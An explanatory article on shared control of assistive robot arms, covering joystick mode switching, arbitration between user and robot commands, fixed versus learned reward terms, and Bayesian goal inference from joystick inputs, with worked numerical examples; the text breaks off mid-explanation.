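# Shared control that learns what the user wants and overrides harmful inputs

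## What shared control is and what the robot has to decide

In shared control, a person and a robot steer one machine together. The person gives commands through a joystick or similar device, the robot's software computes its own commands, and the machine's motion depends on both. Engineers have built shared control systems for surgery, driving and space operations, but the largest application is helping people with disabilities. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024, 49 of which dealt with assistive robots.

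A typical assistive system is a robot arm on a powered wheelchair. Its user has enough arm and hand function to work a joystick but not to lift a cup, so the robot arm does the lifting. Suppose the robot arm faces a table with a red cup to its left, a blue cup to its right and a glass jug straight ahead. The user wants one of the cups but has not told the robot which.

### Driving an arm by joystick

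This is slow work even without the jug. To place the gripper, the user has to set its position in three directions and its orientation about three axes. Opening and closing the fingers adds a seventh degree of freedom, or independent motion. A joystick has only two or three axes, so manufacturers use mode switching, in which the joystick drives one group of motions at a time and a button changes the group.

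*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa) calculates how many modes a user needs to control the JACO, a wheelchair arm made by Kinova. The arm has seven degrees of freedom, but its joystick only tilts in two directions and twists, so it needs at least three modes: one for moving the hand, one for turning the wrist and one for the fingers. A two-axis joystick needs at least four, and many users can manage no more than two axes. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews and home observations in which most participants could operate only one or two degrees of freedom.

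Herlant and colleagues measured how much time people spend switching modes. Six able-bodied people used a similar Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. On average, they spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, with the joystick at rest. The time per switch did not fall significantly with practice, over about half an hour and more than 100 switches per person. Six able-bodied novices are weak evidence about wheelchair users, but three people who used a JACO at home every day described similar problems. They said that eating took so many separate movements that they often left it to their caregivers, and that remembering which mode the arm was in took a lot of concentration.

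Newer arms still have this problem. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 11 non-disabled people used a three-axis joystick to drive a seven-joint arm through three kitchen tasks. With standard mode switching, a trial took 111.9 seconds on average, with 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses in the joystick input. Rearranging the axes so that the user points the gripper and drives it in that direction reduced the averages to 76.8 seconds, 7.4 switches and 31.2 pauses. That is still a lot of switching for tasks such as moving a banana or opening a cabinet.

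Modes also cause mistakes. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes the mode error, in which a user gives the correct command in the wrong mode and gets an undesired result. At the table, a user might forget that the arm is still in translation mode, push the stick forward to tilt the wrist, and send the gripper into the jug. More modes give users more chances to make this error. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Henry, a man with quadriplegia, moves a mobile robot with his head and switches between five modes (drive, arm, wrist, idle and cursor) with a single, double or triple click or by holding the clicker down.

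Software can do some of the mode switching for the user. *In Time and Space* (2023) compared classic control with two versions of a scheme that adapts the available directions of motion to the situation. The average number of mode switches fell from 19.55 to 9.28 and 9.93, and self-rated workload fell from about 34 to about 23 on a 100-point scale. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to choose the mode. These methods change what the joystick controls at a given moment. The robot can also change the motion itself, which raises most of the difficult questions in shared control.

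Many prospective users do not want a fully autonomous arm, even though it would need no joystick. Nanavati and colleagues describe participants who were wary of failures by fully autonomous robots and wanted to be in control at all times. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested an arm with 24 wheelchair users, 23 of whom had limited or no arm and hand function. The researchers chose shared control as a middle ground, citing earlier work in which people felt less in control while a robot ran autonomously, then regained a sense of control and felt less stress when they switched to manual. Autonomy also has a practical obstacle, because an arm at the table still has to find out which cup the user wants.

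### Between teleoperation and autonomy

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) defines direct teleoperation as mapping user inputs straight to robot actions, which leaves all the control to the user. Plain mode switching is a form of direct teleoperation. In supervisory control, the user gives a high-level instruction, such as "fetch the red cup", and the robot works out and executes the motion. In full autonomy, the robot acts without the user. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, place shared control between direct and supervisory control, as a range of designs in which the user steers with some automated help available.

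*A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines shared control more narrowly. The person and the robot must act together in one continuing cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This rules out traded control, in which the person and robot take turns, as when an arm waits for a button press and then grasps the cup by itself. An arm that bends the user's path towards the cup while the user is still steering does count as shared control. The wheelchair arm meets the condition about performing the task alone quite well, since the user could reach the cup by mode switching, given time, and the robot could reach it if it knew which cup the user wanted.

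The history of shared control begins in the 1940s and 1950s, when Raymond Goertz built manipulators that let operators handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. Operators moved his earliest versions one motor at a time with on–off switches. Niemeyer and colleagues describe these versions as slow and awkward, much as JACO users describe their arm's control modes. In 1967, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control for settings such as space, where long signal delays made direct steering impractical.

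Hagenow and colleagues date the term "shared control" to the early 1970s and the development of an "autonomous control subsystem" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Freedy, Hull and colleagues (1971) describe a subsystem of that name in *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control*. At first the computer only observed the operator, building a decision policy based on conditional probabilities. It then gradually took over until the operator did little more than start and stop actions. The link to JPL rests on Hagenow and colleagues' survey. Freedy, Weltman and Lyman (1972), in *Learning control systems using computer with application to remote manipulation*, give their affiliation as Perceptronics, a company in Encino, California. JPL did run research under the name "shared control", and its *Shared and Traded Control for Remote Teleoperation* describes a two-armed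 system on which the operator and computer shared control for some tasks and the computer ran others by itself.

Two later techniques became standard components of shared control, although their inventors did not present them that way. Oussama Khatib's potential fields (1986) treat goals as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it, so the software pushes the gripper away harder as it nears the jug. Louis Rosenberg's virtual fixtures (1993) are software barriers and guides. *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks* (2019) explains that they can close off sensitive areas of the workspace. Niemeyer and colleagues borrow the comparison to a ruler, which helps a person draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. A virtual fixture guides a gripper in the same way, and a programmer can move or soften the fixture.

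The robot arm of the German experiment ROTEX flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. Signals took six to seven seconds to go from the ground to the arm and back, too long for an operator to correct a grasp by watching it, so the arm made fine adjustments using its own sensors. ROTEX was also among the earliest projects to use the term "shared autonomy". Some later authors reserve that term for systems that adjust their own level of help, but Hagenow and colleagues use it interchangeably with "shared control" because they found the two terms so mixed in practice. Here, "shared control" covers both.

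### States, actions and rewards

To decide how to help, the robot needs a way to score motions. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses the terms of sequential decision-making, which can also describe most of the work on learned assistance.

The state, x, is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the arm's joint angles, how far the gripper is open, and the positions of the cups and the jug. The user input, u, is the command the person gives at one moment, such as pushing the joystick left. The action, a, is the command the arm executes. In direct teleoperation, u determines a. In shared control, the robot receives u and then chooses a, which may differ from u. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for instance "move left until the red cup is between the fingers, then close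 them".

A reward function scores states and actions by how well they serve the task. For a user who wants the red cup, it might take off one point for every time step before the gripper reaches that cup and 100 points for hitting the jug. For a user who wants the blue cup the reward function differs in which cup ends the penalties, while the jug costs the same. (Javdani and colleagues work with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.)

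Reward alone is short-sighted. A step to the left and a step to the right each cost one point now, whichever cup the user wants, and the difference shows up only later. The action value captures it. This is the total future reward from taking an action now and acting well afterwards:

Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + V(x′)

Here R(x, a) is the reward for the present step, x′ is the state it leads to, and V(x′) is the best total obtainable from there. Take a moment when the gripper is one step short of the jug and each cup is five steps away to the side, and let contact with the jug end the attempt at −100. The action values are then:

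| Action | If the user wants the red cup | If the user wants the blue cup |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −5 | −7 |
| Hold still | −6 | −6 |
| Right | −7 | −5 |
| Forward, into the jug | −100 | −100 |

Moving left scores −5 for the red cup because it takes one step and leaves four more. It scores −7 for the blue cup because it takes one step and leaves six more.

The robot can compute every number in this table and still be uncertain which column applies. In Javdani and colleagues' model, the user follows a policy for a single goal, and the robot has a value function for each possible goal. The robot reads the user's input, updates its probabilities over the goals and selects an action. The arm moves, the user and robot both observe the new state, and the cycle repeats. The model assumes that the user neither switches goals nor changes tactics in response to the help, though real users may do both.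 Under this assumption, the robot alone has to work out the goal.

### Three decisions at every time step

In each cycle, the robot has to decide what the user wants. Its answer is a belief, a set of probabilities such as 70% for the red cup and 30% for the blue. A push to the left is weak evidence for the red cup, because it could also come from a tremor, a mode error or a detour round the jug. Robots usually allow for this by assuming that users pick better inputs more often than worse ones but don't always pick the best.

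Given a belief, the robot has to decide how much to help. Arbitration is the rule that combines the user's input with the robot's own command. Hagenow and colleagues list it as one of the main parts of a shared control design, along with the form of the user's input and the robot's autonomy. The simplest form of arbitration is an assistance level between 0, where the user's command goes through unchanged, and 1, where the robot's command replaces it. If the robot helps too little, the user still has to do the mode switching described above, and if it helps too much, the user loses the control that users ask to keep.

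The robot also has to decide whether to let each input through. The assistance level does not determine this, because if the user pushes forward at the jug and the robot supplies 30% of the command, the other 70% is still the user's forward push. The robot overrides an input whenever it does not execute it as given, either by changing it (a correction) or by stopping it (a block).

Errors in one decision spread to the others. Suppose the robot has wrongly inferred that the user wants the blue cup and steers right. The user pushes left to resist. That push is the only signal that could fix the robot's mistake, but it looks like a poor input for reaching the blue cup, so a robot that trusts its inference will correct the push.

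### Two reasons to override

The table shows two different reasons for the robot to interfere. The first is that an input may serve the user's goal poorly. If the robot believes the user wants the blue cup and the user pushes left, the input scores −7, when another input would have scored −5. The second is that an input may be harmful whichever cup the user wants, as when the user pushes forward.

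When a robot overrides an input because it serves the user's aim badly, the override is only as sound as the robot's belief about that aim. If the user wanted the red cup, moving left was the best input and the robot was wrong to override it. Overriding the push into the jug requires no belief about which cup the user wants, only an accurate estimate of where the jug is. Javdani and colleagues recognise a separate family of methods of this second kind, which change the user's inputs as little as possible to preserve some property, such as collision avoidance, without necessarily knowing the goal. They also point out that methods that constrain inputs generally rely on input devices with many degrees of freedom, which disabled users often cannot operate. An arm that only guards the jug would still leave its user switching modes, so an assistive arm has reason to estimate the aim as well.

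The line between the two grounds depends on what the designer counts as harm. A user who wants to pour from the jug has to touch it, and for that user the −100 in the bottom row is a mistake in the reward function. The grounds also differ in how much time the user has to respond. Abbink and colleagues hold that when person and robot conflict, the person should have the time and ability to influence what the robot does. A drift towards the wrong cup loses a point or two per step, and the user can push back. When the gripper is one step from the glass, the robot has to act before the user can object.

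## Choosing which parts of the reward are fixed and which are learned

The designer has to decide which terms of the reward function to write in advance and which the robot should learn from the user. A penalty written in advance, such as the −100 for hitting the jug, will be wrong for some users, including anyone who wants to pour from it. But if the robot has to learn the penalty, it might knock over the jug once or twice before its estimate is any good.

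### Known and unknown terms

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the split as a sum:

R(x, a, x′) = R_known(x, a, x′) + R_user(x, a, x′)

The known part of the reward contains terms a designer can specify without meeting the user, such as avoiding collisions. The user part depends on information that only the user has. The robot never sees the formula for the user part and receives only the feedback it produces, typically one signal at the end of the task that indicates whether the robot succeeded. At the table, the known part would cover the jug, the tabletop and the arm's joint limits, while the user part would cover which cup to fetch and how to carry it.

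Fixed terms can also cover how the robot helps. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, the robot's cost for each goal is the user's cost plus the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's command. The second term penalizes the robot for departing from the command, whichever goal the user has. BRACE, the system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), rewards progress towards the goal, avoiding hazards, preserving the user's agency and avoiding unnecessary help. To move it to a new task, a designer mainly sets two weights, one for caution near obstacles and one for how readily the system helps.

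It is reasonable to fix a reward term if every user would agree on it and a mistake would do damage before the robot could learn to avoid it. Joint limits meet both conditions, so the designer can fix them, but the robot has to learn which cup the user wants. Users agree only partly about clearance from obstacles. None wants to hit the jug, but one may drive straight to a cup while another takes a longer route to stay well away from the jug. The designer can fix a minimum distance and let the robot learn how much more each user likes.

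The user who wants to pour needs a different fix. The designer could make the penalty depend on the goal, so that the robot loses 100 points for touching the jug unless the user is reaching for it. But the jug's protection would then depend on the robot's belief about the goal, which it did not under the plain −100 penalty.

### Four forms for the unknown part

The form of the user part limits what the robot can ever learn about the user, however much data it collects.

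| Form | What it needs | What it allows | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of goals | Each goal's position and a way to reach it | Quick inference from a few inputs | A goal off the list, or a personal way of reaching one |
| Weighted sum of named features | A formula for each feature | Trade-offs that differ between users | Anything that no feature measures |
| Reward network | Demonstrations, corrections or rankings from the user | Preferences that nobody named in advance | Anything missing from the state |
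| Goals proposed at run time | A vision-language model and a way to carry out its proposals | Objects and tasks that nobody listed | Fine detail of motion, such as path or style |

When the list of goals is fixed, as in a model like that of Javdani and colleagues, the system only has to learn which goal the user wants, red or blue, and a few joystick inputs may be enough to tell.

A fixed list of goals causes difficulty when the user wants something that isn't on it. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a user trying to open a drawer with help from a robot whose list contained only a notepad and some tape. The notepad lay next to the drawer, so the user's first inputs were consistent with reaching for it. The robot's confidence in the notepad rose steadily, and the attempt ended in deadlock, with the user steering towards the drawer and the robot resisting. This was a single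 illustrative trial, so it doesn't give a failure rate, but trying again would not have helped because the user's inputs could not add the drawer to the list.

**A weighted sum of named features.** A feature is a measurable property of the state, such as the distance to the red cup, the tilt of the gripper or its height above the table. The reward is a weighted sum:

r(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₙφₙ(x)

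The designer writes the features φ, and the robot learns the weights θ. A user carrying a full cup might penalise tilt heavily, while a user carrying an empty one might care only about speed. Because there are only a few weights to learn, the robot can estimate them by applying Bayes' rule to the user's behaviour, including physical pushes on the arm.

A missing feature causes much the same trouble as a missing goal. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey simulated 500 users who weighted three features differently. Each user gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two motions they preferred. With all three features, the feature-based method DemPref learned better than a neural network that was given none of them. With one feature removed, DemPref got worse with more answers,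 because it treated every answer as evidence about the two remaining features, and it ended up behind the network.

Mehta and Losey's reward network takes the state and outputs a score, with no features required. It learns from demonstrations, in which the person guides the arm by hand through the whole task; corrections, in which the person pushes the arm to change part of its motion; and preferences, in which the person ranks motions the robot has performed.

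Nobody has to supply the scores, because the network learns from comparisons. The software takes a demonstrated path and bends it slightly to make nearby alternatives. It then trains the network to score the user's path, ξ, above each alternative, ξ′. The modelled probability that the user's path is better is:

P(ξ better than ξ′) = exp R(ξ) / (exp R(ξ) + exp R(ξ′))

Here R is the total score along a path. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73, and training pushes it towards 1. A corrected motion has to score higher than both the motion it replaced and bent copies of itself. A preference shows only that the user chose one motion over another, so the software makes no bent copies of the chosen motion. Mehta and Losey add the three training losses and train three networks. The robot can then ask the user about pairs of motions on which the networks disagree. Finally, an optimiser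 searches for the path with the highest total score.

This flexibility reduces accuracy when the designer already knows the right features. In tests with ten simulated users and a real arm, the network did no better than two feature-based methods when all three had every relevant feature, and it did worse than both on a task that required keeping a cup upright. When none of the methods had any features, the network did best on all three tasks.

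Mehta and Losey also tested 15 people, five per task. After six inputs, the network's paths were significantly closer to the intended task than those of two other methods on every task, and it beat a third method on one task. None of these other methods used named features, so the evidence comparing features with networks comes from tests with simulated users.

Wheelchair users who cannot lift a cup may also be unable to push a robot arm through a demonstration. Mehta and Losey describe a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the real goal. The training method assumes inputs are right on average, so it would learn the shorter reach. They suggest such a teacher could still rank motions accurately, but they have not built a system that detects which kind of feedback is biased.

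**Goals proposed at run time.** The fourth form returns to a list of goals, but software writes the list once the robot is in the scene. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. In one query, the model receives the robot's camera image and lists plausible tasks as multiple-choice options. At the table, these might be picking up the red cup, the blue cup or the jug. In another query, it receives recent images of the robot moving under the user's control, with an arrow marking the gripper's motion, and picks an option.

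Casper runs the second query several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the offer with a key press. If the user accepts, the robot carries out one of eight prewritten skills, such as picking up an object, pouring or pressing a button.

Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper to drive a two-armed mobile robot through three multi-step tasks. Their average success rate was 88.9%, compared with 76.4% when they drove without help. The rates were 45.0% and 40.3% with two older methods that infer the target from the gripper's movement. Both methods used Casper's skills and its choice of skill, so the gap mostly reflects how well each system picked the object. The results also show that help towards the wrong object can be much worse than no help. In an offline test, an older method predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into a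 box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan.

Casper chooses from a fixed list of skills but can apply them to objects outside any preset list. It represents the user's aim as a skill plus an object, so it can represent "pick up the red cup" but not a particular path or style of carrying. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the absence of disabled participants. Under Abbink and colleagues' narrower definition of shared control, Casper is traded control because the robot takes over once the user has confirmed.

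Two newer systems loosen the limit on skills. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has a language model keep proposing goals, weights each goal by how well it fits the user's inputs, and has the model write code to help with it. *I See What You Want* (2026) generates a text description of the operator's intended mission and passes it to a robot policy that follows written instructions. A text instruction such as "carry the cup level" doesn't specify how long a detour the robot should take to keep the cup level, whereas a reward function does.

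### Learning repeated tasks without a reward

Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, object that shared control methods need a list of goals or a reward function before they start. Their alternative, which they later developed into SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction), needs neither. It relies on people repeating tasks. For example, someone who opens the same fridge every day gives the robot a new demonstration each time.

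SARI uses three neural networks. An encoder turns the user's recent commands and the arm's positions into a few numbers that represent the task. A policy network uses those numbers and the arm's current state to output a command. Training adjusts these two networks so that, given the start of a past session, the policy's output matches what the user did next. The encoder's input leaves out the robot's commands so that the robot's help isn't used as evidence of what the user wants. However, the input still includes the arm's positions, which that help has affected.

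The third network, a discriminator, judges whether the current input resembles past sessions. It trains on real sessions and on artificially distorted copies. Its output sets the assistance level β:

a = β·a_R + (1 − β)·a_H

Here a_R is the robot's command and a_H is the user's. Familiar inputs move β towards 1, and unfamiliar ones move it towards 0, which returns control to the user. Between sessions, the robot adds the latest recording to its data and retrains.

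SARI imitates behaviour rather than recovering a reward function. It can produce the command this user would probably give next, but it has no scores for the alternatives, so it could not learn that moving left is worth −5 and driving into the jug −100. Its recorded state also describes the arm but not the objects around it, so if a carer puts the jug in the path of a learned motion, the policy network's input does not change.

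#### How far SARI can pull the user off target

Jonnavittula and colleagues derive a limit on the error when the user wants something new. Suppose the arm moves along a line. The user has always driven it to one goal and now wants another, a distance d away. The analysis assumes that the user's commands are proportional to the remaining distance, plus random noise, and that SARI has copied the old behaviour perfectly. If the robot is as confident as the designer's cap on assistance, β_max, allows, the expected error e eventually falls within:

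e ≤ β_max · d

At this limit, the user's pull towards the new goal cancels the robot's pull towards the old one. If the average assistance level, β̄, is below the cap, the limit is smaller:

e ≤ β̄ · σ_past² / (σ_past² + σ_now²) · d

The two σ terms are the amounts of noise in the user's past and present inputs. The average assistance level falls along a bell curve as the goals move apart:

β̄ = exp(−d² / 2(σ_past² + σ_now²)) / √(2π(σ_past² + σ_now²))

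With a cap of 0.6, both noise levels at 0.1 and distances in metres, goals 40 cm apart give a β̄ of about 0.05 and an error limit of about 1 cm. For goals 20 cm apart, the formula for β̄ gives a value above the cap, so the first limit applies and the error can reach 12 cm. The worst case is therefore a new goal close to a familiar one, such as a second cup next to the usual cup.

In tests on a real robot arm with a simulated user, the error closely matched the second formula where it applied, and stayed below the value given by the first. Both formulas describe where the arm ends up, not what it hits on the way.

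#### The three user studies

In the first study, ten non-disabled people began by reaching for two objects that the robot already knew. SARI and a goal-list method both reduced effort, measured as time spent steering relative to the average time for the task. The two methods did not differ significantly (p = .370 for one object and p = .203 for the other), but ten people are too few to show that they are equally good. The participants then reached for a new cup and opened a drawer, nine times each, and the robot retrained after every three attempts. After training on six repetitions, SARI significantly reduced the effort of opening the drawer compared with steering unaided (t(29) = 10.5, p < .001). Training on all the tasks together did not significantly change the results on the three reaching tasks.

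The second study compared SARI with CASA, which learns a cost function for each task and then infers which task the user is attempting. Ten other non-disabled people dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred, with assistance capped at 0.6. On familiar tasks, SARI's commands opposed the user's less of the time than CASA's did. Unfamiliar tasks took longer with CASA, whose average confidence stayed near the cap, while SARI's was significantly lower. Nine of the ten preferred SARI.

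CASA's slowdown came from mistaking new tasks for old ones. That is a fault in deciding when to trust learned costs, so it does not show that imitation beats reward learning in general. SARI did train much faster, taking under ten minutes per model compared with more than eight hours for CASA. Experts, not participants, supplied the training demonstrations, so the study did not test learning from a user's own habits.

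The third study had one disabled participant, who operates robot arms daily and controlled the study's arm remotely through a web page. In an hour, the participant completed six trials, one for each combination of two familiar tasks and three methods. SARI and CASA both reduced the time spent giving input, and SARI opposed the user less. One trial per condition is enough to show that the system can work for such a user, but gives little evidence of how reliably it does.

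Long-term use raises problems that these studies were too short to test. In simulation, SARI's error stayed roughly constant for up to 20 goals, but its performance fell as the number of more complex skills rose to eight. Users who come to trust the robot's help may also stop steering, which gives it less behaviour to learn from.

### When other terms outvote a collision penalty

Writing a collision penalty in advance stops the robot from unlearning it. It does not stop the rest of the reward from outweighing it.

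Suppose the gripper is holding the red cup and the user wants to put it down beside the blue one. The direct path takes three steps and knocks the jug, while the path around it takes nine. Contact takes off 100 points, but this time the attempt continues afterwards. The robot has learned from the user how many points to take off for each step.

| Learned cost per step | Direct path, hitting the jug | Way round | Robot's choice |
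|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 − 100 = −103 | −9 | Way round |
| 10 | −30 − 100 = −130 | −90 | Way round |
| 20 | −60 − 100 = −160 | −180 | Direct path |

The penalty for hitting the jug is 100 points in every row. The direct path saves six steps, so it scores higher once each step loses more than about 16.7 points. An impatient user could therefore teach the robot to hit the jug unintentionally.

Uncertainty has the same effect even when the penalty for each step is small. If the direct path has only a 5% chance of hitting the jug, the expected penalty is 5 points. At one point per step, the direct path scores −8 and the way round −9, so the robot takes the direct path. Raising the penalty for hitting the jug to a million points would stop this, but a one-in-10,000 chance of contact would then carry an expected penalty of 100 points, and the arm might not reach for a cup anywhere near the jug.

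BRACE includes collision avoidance as a term in a sum of this kind. Removing the term hurt early learning, but the cumulative reward eventually recovered. That recovery doesn't show that the term was unnecessary for safety, because faster progress can offset collisions in the total.

A reward network can make the problem worse. Mehta and Losey limit their network's output to between −1 and +1 for each state, so one moment of contact can lower a path's total by at most two points compared with the best possible state. Designers can instead use a hard constraint, so that the robot discards every path that touches the jug and compares the scores of the rest. Mehta and Losey say designers can add workspace and speed limits to the path search. Without such limits, designers cannot guarantee that the robot will learn motions that are safe around people.

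## Inferring the reward from the user's inputs

Once the designer fixes some terms of the reward, the robot has to estimate the others from the user's actions. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for a reward function that would explain someone's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good actions.

People solve a similar problem when they watch each other. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, describes an observer who assumes that people tend to act rationally towards their goals, given the constraints around them, and infers the goal from their actions. A robot can do the same if it has a model of how the user would act for each goal. The model has to allow for mistakes, because if the robot assumed that users always pick the best input, a single slip to the right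 would permanently rule out the red cup.

### From costs to probabilities

Javdani and colleagues use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Let ξ be a sequence of states and user inputs, and let C_g(ξ) be its total cost if the user's goal is g. Suppose the robot has only the average cost of the sequences a user produces, not how often the user produces each one. Many probability distributions over sequences fit that average. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the average allows and so assumes nothing else about the user.

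In symbols, the method maximises

−Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ)

subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and Σ p(ξ) C_g(ξ) equals the known average. Setting the derivative to zero for each sequence gives log p(ξ) = −β·C_g(ξ) + constant, and therefore:

p(ξ | g) = exp(−β·C_g(ξ)) / Z_g

Z_g is the sum of exp(−β·C_g(ξ)) over all sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constraint on the average cost determines β. A user whose average cost is close to the lowest possible has a high β and almost always does the best thing. A user with a β of zero moves the stick at random. This is the noisily rational user model, which many robotics papers call Boltzmann rationality. In support of it, Javdani and colleagues also cite Ziebart's proof that the same formula minimises the worst-case error in predicting the user.

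If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the robot can use the same formula to learn the weights from demonstrations. To make a demonstration more probable, the software changes each weight in proportion to the feature's total in the demonstration minus the total the model currently predicts. If the user keeps the cup more level than the model predicts, the weight on keeping it level goes up. The weights stop changing when the two totals match.

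A robot that is helping in real time cannot wait for the whole sequence. It needs the probability of the one input it has just received. To get this, it adds up exp(−cost) for every sequence that begins with that input, then divides by the sum for all sequences. With β folded into the costs, a recursion does the adding:

Q̃(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + Ṽ(x′)

Ṽ(x) = −log Σ exp(−Q̃(x, u)), summed over the inputs u

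p(u | x, g) = exp(Ṽ(x) − Q̃(x, u))

Q̃ is the cost of giving input u now and then continuing as a noisily rational user would. Ṽ is a "soft minimum" of those costs over the possible inputs. The soft minimum of 5 and 9 is 4.98, barely below the smaller number. The soft minimum of 5 and 5 is 4.31, because having two equally good ways to finish makes the state better than having one. The software computes these values backwards from the end of the task, where the remaining cost is known.

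### One push of the joystick

Take a moment when the gripper is still well short of the jug, so that moving forward is safe and brings it a little closer to both cups. If the goal is the red cup, left is the best input, forward costs 0.5 more and right costs 2 more. For the blue cup, the costs of left and right swap. With β at 1, the model gives:

| Input | Extra cost if red | Probability if red | Extra cost if blue | Probability if blue | Belief in red afterwards, starting from 0.50 |
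|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Forward | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Right | 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier belief in each goal by the probability of the input under that goal and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p(g | u) = p(u | g)·p(g) / Σ p(u | g′)·p(g′), summed over the goals g′

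For one push to the left, this is (0.57 × 0.5) / (0.57 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5), or about 0.88. A push forward is equally likely under both goals, so it does not change the belief.

With two goals, the logarithm of the odds is easier to track. Each left adds 2 to the log-odds of red, each forward adds 0 and each right subtracts 2. If a user pushes left and then accidentally right, the probability of red returns to 0.50, and one more left brings it back to 0.88. No single slip can rule a goal out, but the user needs a correct input to undo each one.

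Halving all the costs is the same as halving β and describes a noisier user. Each push left or right then shifts the log-odds by only 1. The first push left raises the belief in red to about 0.73, and the user has to push left again to reach 0.88. A robot that assumes too high a β for someone with a tremor will be nearly certain of the wrong cup after two stray pushes, while one that assumes too low a β for a skilled user will be slow to help. Small errors in this assumption can matter. Masters and Sardina, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, report that leading goal-recognition systems give counter-intuitive results when the person or machine they observe is only slightly irrational.

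How much an input reveals also depends on the list of goals. Suppose the jug is added as a third goal, for a user who wants to pour from it, and that for this goal forward is best while left and right each have a cost 1.5 higher. The probability of a forward push is then 0.69 if the user wants the jug and 0.35 if the user wants either cup. If all three goals start out equally likely, one forward push raises the jug's probability to 0.50. Without the jug on the list, the two cups stay equally likely however many times the user pushes forward. When even the most likely goal has a low probability, the user may therefore want something that isn't on the list, which matters when the robot decides whether to obey.

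### The approximation for continuous motion

The recursion has to visit every state and every input. That works on a small grid, but a robot arm moves through a continuous space in six or more dimensions. Javdani and colleagues borrow a shortcut from Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, who approximate the sum over all paths by looking only at paths close to the best one. If the cost curves upwards at the same rate around every best path, the correction terms cancel, and the ordinary minimum costs V and Q can replace the soft ones:

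p(u | x, g) ≈ exp(V(x) − Q(x, u))

The best input now scores 1, and any other scores exp(−extra cost). These scores do not add up to 1, so only their ratios across goals are meaningful. For the two cups, the probability is still 1 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88, because the missing totals were equal. With the jug included, the totals differ, and one forward push raises the jug's probability to 0.45 instead of 0.50. The approximation changes the probability in the right direction, but by slightly the wrong amount.

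The robot still needs V for every goal, many times a second. Javdani and colleagues chose a cost function simple enough that a formula gives V. Far from a target, the cost per time step is constant. Within a set distance, it falls linearly to zero. They chose this shape after observing that users move quickly towards an object, then slow down to line up the gripper. With this cost function, when the robot is far from the objects, the belief shifts towards the goal that the user's input makes the most progress towards. The program updates its belief and its assistance 50 times a second.

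A user can also grasp a cup in several ways, such as by the handle or from above. Javdani and colleagues give each grasp its own cost and take the soft minimum over all the grasps for one object. An input that fits any of these grasps then counts as evidence that the user wants the object, so the user doesn't have to approach it the way the designer expected.

Their cost function leaves out obstacles, and they suggest that adding collision avoidance might improve performance. At the table, the omission would affect the inference as well as the motion. A user who swings right around the jug to reach the red cup is not moving straight towards it, so the robot would count the detour as evidence for the blue cup.

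### Why the robot must not count its own motion

A common simplification is to infer the goal only from where the gripper started and where it is now, ignoring the individual inputs. If the gripper has travelled most of the way to the red cup, the red cup is probably the goal. This works when the user makes every movement, but in shared control the robot makes some of them, moving towards the goal it already considers most likely. Javdani and colleagues warn that the simplification then creates positive feedback, because the robot's own movements increase its confidence in that goal.

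Suppose the user wants the blue cup, but two accidental pushes have raised the robot's belief that the user wants the red cup to 0.98. The robot starts to move left, and the user pushes right in response. In the right-hand column, the robot treats each of its own steps to the left as a left push by the user.

| Corrective pushes to the right | Belief in red, counting user inputs only | Belief in red, also counting the robot's steps |
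|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Each push to the right subtracts 2 from the log-odds, and the robot's next step adds 2 back, so the user can resist indefinitely without lasting effect on the robot's belief. A user who lets go of the stick does worse, because the robot's steps then raise the log-odds unopposed.

Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying together only the probabilities of the user's inputs, each judged at the state in which the user gave it:

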